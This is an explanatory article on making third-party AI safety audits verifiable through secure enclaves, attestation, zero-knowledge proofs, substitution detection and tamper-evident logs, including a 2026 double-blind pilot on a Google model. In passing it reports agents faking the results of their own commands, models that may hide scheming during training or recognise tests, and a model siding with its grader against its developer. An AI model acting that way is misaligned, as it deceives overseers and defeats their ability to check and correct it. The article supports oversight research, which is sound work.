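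The auditor's test questions also need protection. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read every question. Even if a contract forbids keeping the questions, some may end up in training data, and the model could then do well on the test without being any safer. Trask and colleagues cite research that they read as finding strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

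Keeping the tasks secret prevents this, but the developer then has to trust the auditor not to rig the test. The auditor can reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of the tasks beforehand, so that it can't swap in harder ones later, and by showing the developer a random sample afterwards.

### Inside the sealed computer

The sealed computer is a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, a part of a machine that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Normally, a company that rents out computers could look at anything running on them, or run a different program from the one the customer sent and return false results. In an enclave, the chip encrypts everything in memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops, so the owner sees only scrambled data.

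The developer and the auditor also need to know what software the enclave is running. Each chip makes a signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the list of hashes to produce a hardware attestation. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. It also checks that the attestation contains a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The parties send in the encrypted weights and tasks only after these checks succeed.

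An attestation shows which software is running but not whether that software is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave with remote login left on. Its attestation would be valid, but an administrator could log in afterwards and change the code. Someone therefore has to read the source code, and others should be able to rebuild the program from it and get the same hash.

That is awkward when the code is secret too. The developer may not want to reveal how it runs its model, and the auditor may not want to reveal how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A checking program would confirm that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send data anywhere, so the auditor could approve the code without reading those parts.

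Everyone still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which keeps some of the lowest-level software secret and issues the certificates. Outsiders also find flaws, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks on enclaves. Trask and colleagues are therefore a little too reassuring when they argue that the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude to break the guarantees. *Attestable Audits* suggests running an audit on chips from more than one manufacturer so that readers can choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the secrets.

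When the test ends, the enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the audit code and the tasks to the result. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing it in a transparency log, a public register designed to expose any later deletion or change. The developer then cannot raise the score or attach it to another model, and the auditor cannot lower it. Both still depend on the audit code to detect any unauthorised action.

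### What an enclave costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype using Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They compressed it to 4 bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors. For comparison, they also ran the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, the kind of hardware that developers normally use. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

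| | Processors with enclave | Processors without enclave | Graphics chip without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for the processors without an enclave. If each of 3,000 agent runs produced 20,000 tokens, the prototype would take about a year and cost about $3,500, while the graphics chip would take three and a half days and cost about $72.

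Most of the overhead came from the slow processors. Newer graphics chips can run enclaves themselves, and Schnabl and colleagues expected them to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, but they took that figure from measurements NVIDIA published in 2023.

Under the protocol, a developer could have a compressed copy of a model tested while serving customers the full version. A signed record would show that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered fewer knowledge questions correctly than the full one, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. An auditor should not assume that a compressed model and the full version would break rules equally often.

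### Testing a Google model on prompts Google could not see

The August 2026 pilot used an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip in Google's own cloud. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that had been generally available for more than a year. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, collected each side's code and data and ran the code only after both sides had approved it.

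AVERI carried out the first evaluation with prompts from the private part of AILuminate, a benchmark developed by the nonprofit MLCommons. AILuminate tests whether models give harmful replies on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* reports 12,000 private prompts per language and another 12,000 available for practice. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran an evaluation with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

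Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the model's responses either. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024 used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had anything to lose if the protection failed.

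But the pilot fell short of its design, as MINT Research explains. Rewriting all of Google's code with open components would have taken too much work, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", and AVERI went ahead knowing this. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system because Google builds it with private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

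These gaps matter more because Google both ran the cloud and owned the model. An enclave normally protects a customer from a cloud company that has little reason to cheat. Here, AVERI was trying to keep its prompts from Google but had to trust Google about the parts it could not check. A cloud company with no interest in the result would be a better host.

AVERI decrypted and graded the responses from its run and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method could work but not how safe Gemini is. The evidence that it worked comes from the participants, who wrote the technical report together. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the pilot but accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. OpenMined lists Google among its early funders. AVERI also belongs to the MLCommons working group on AI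 risk, alongside Amazon and Anthropic, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. None of this suggests that the results were false, but an unconnected organisation should repeat the exercise before a law relies on it.

AVERI might not do this work regularly. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the organisation as an action-oriented think tank that is "not trying to be the auditors exactly".

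The pilot also did not test an agent. To check the running claim, the enclave would have to contain simulated files, websites and machines for the agent to use, because secrets could leak through a connection to the real internet. The enclave would probably need many chips, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one. The technical report names enclaves spanning clusters of chips as the next milestone. For now, the main expense is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

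### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that the weights with the published hash produce a particular output from a particular input, while keeping the weights secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to whole benchmarks.

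The proving software converts the model into a fixed series of arithmetic steps and produces two keys. The developer uses one key to generate a proof for each answer, which takes far more computing than producing the answer. Anyone with the other key can check the proof quickly. The developer can then bundle the proofs into a verified score, which stops it from inventing results. Readers must trust the mathematics and the software, but not a chip manufacturer.

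The developer runs the test and sees every input, so the auditor's tasks do not stay secret. The auditor could wait to reveal the tasks until the developer had committed to its weights, but could not safely reuse them.

The computation required is a bigger obstacle. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on models that recognise handwritten digits and on nanoGPT, a small language model built to replicate GPT-2. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates, so the 3,000 agent runs would need 60 million proofs, although many computers could work on them at once. Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own. The method looks more useful for spot checks than for a full audit of a frontier agent.

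### Whether customers get the model that was tested

The signed result covers only the model that entered the enclave, and customers might get a different one. Schnabl and colleagues would close this gap by running the commercial service in enclaves too. The enclave would start only if the model's hash matched the audited one, and every answer would carry a signature linking it to the audit result. This would prevent the developer from secretly substituting another model, but the developer would have to move the whole service into enclaves, and customers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

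Spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs would change the service less. Under South and colleagues' "predict, then prove" approach, the customer gets an answer immediately and the developer proves later which model produced it. To save computing, the developer could prove only the answers that someone challenges. If the developer secretly sent 5% of requests to another model and customers challenged 59 answers at random, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of those answers came from the substitute. The developer would almost certainly be unable to produce a matching proof for that answer.

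If the developer will not cooperate, an outsider can look for statistical differences in the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might replace the advertised model with a smaller one, a compressed or retrained version, or something unrelated. An auditor who sees only the answers has to detect the substitution without accusing honest providers. One way is to ask the service and a genuine copy of the model the same questions many times. If the genuine model names blue as its favourite colour in 60% of its answers and the service does so in 20%, they are probably not the same model.

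*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a method of this kind by changing the model or its settings for all requests. The method estimated what share of the answers came from another model and flagged suspicious services.

| What the provider changed | Estimated share from another model | How often the method flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the answers, slightly | 4% | 8% |
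| Randomness of the answers, greatly increased | 11% | 30% |
| Randomness removed entirely | 30% | 60% |
| Amount of reasoning, from minimum to high or the reverse | 14% | 61% |
| The model itself | 53% | 78% |

When the substitution was complete, the method missed it 22% of the time and, on average, estimated the substituted share at only about half. It also flagged a change in reasoning effort almost as often as a change of model. A customer who suspects fraud might consider that a false alarm, but a safety auditor would want to know, because an agent that reasons less may behave differently.

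That study and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models from 10 families, are about intermediaries that pass requests on to other companies' models. An auditor who suspects an intermediary can compare its answers with those from the developer's own service. If the auditor suspects the developer, they need another source of genuine answers, which an enclave test could provide. The comparison questions would have to look like ordinary use, or the developer could recognise them and send them to the tested model. Even then, a retrained version that differed only in rare unauthorised actions would probably pass the comparison.

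Developers also change their models for good reasons, and even a tiny update produces a new hash. If every update required a new audit, developers might delay fixing faults, so a law would have to specify which changes require one.

### A valid signature and a safe model

These tools can prove that a given test ran on a given model and produced a given result, but not that the test measures safety. Some auditors of hiring software in New York City used random numbers in place of real applicants' scores, and an enclave would have produced a valid signature for those audits too. The tools also cannot prove that the model behaves the same way in use, especially if it can detect a test.

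Testing the model also cannot show what the company did, such as whether OpenAI paused the workloads it says it paused. An auditor would need records made at the time to check that.

Hashes can make such records hard to alter unnoticed. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, and the company regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider. Suppose a monitor failed on 10 June and the company gave the outsider a hash on 30 June. If the company deleted the entry about the failure the following September, every later hash would change, and the log would no longer match the hash the outsider holds.

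But the company could still have written a false entry in June, or none at all. Having the monitoring system write an entry automatically every minute helps, because a failure then leaves a visible gap. Agents should not be able to write to the log, since some of those in the Hugging Face break-in faked the results of their own commands. Records of conduct are weaker evidence than a signed test result, because the signature covers the test itself, while a log shows only that nobody has changed an entry since it was written.

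Someone also has to read the records, which may contain secrets. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes putting an openly available language model in an enclave to repeatedly check a company's internal practices. An outside auditor could verify which model had made the checks without seeing everything it read. The model might still misread the records, and the company might leave some out.

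Similar records could help with claims about training. In a July 2026 proposal described by MINT Research, Apollo Research argues that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and hide them by the end. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. It has studied intermediate versions from one OpenAI training run, after giving them some further training of its own. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Auditors cannot learn this history from a hash of the finished model. If the developer logged a hash of each version when saving it, the developer could not later pass off a cleaner version as the original.

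### The objections these tools answer

Enclaves are a good answer to developers who object that a right to testing would put their weights at risk, because the auditor never receives the weights. In principle, an auditor could also send in approved code that examines the model's activations and returns only a summary, but the Google pilot did not try this. An attacker who can question a model enough may still be able to copy part of it from its answers, and Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own design. Enclaves also do not protect what an embedded assessor learns by talking to engineers.

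Secure enclaves could partly address the worry that auditors will soften their findings to keep a client. If the enclave sent its signed score straight to a public log, the auditor could not change it. However, the parties decide in advance who receives the result, so a law would have to require publication. An auditor who wanted another contract could still choose easy tasks.

The computing overhead could be small, but lawyers and engineers have to approve each arrangement. Shared standards would let several audits reuse the same approved code. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends that standards bodies set technical protocols for audits and that national authorities oversee the field. Shared standards would save experts time on set-up, but they would not supply the experts needed to design good tests or judge doubtful runs.

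None of these tools can make an unwilling developer take part. The developer has to supply the weights, and in Trask and colleagues' design, whoever launches the enclave can switch it off. A developer that expected a bad result could end the test early and blame a technical fault. A statute could prevent this by requiring someone else to host the enclave, or by treating an unexplained shutdown as a refusal.
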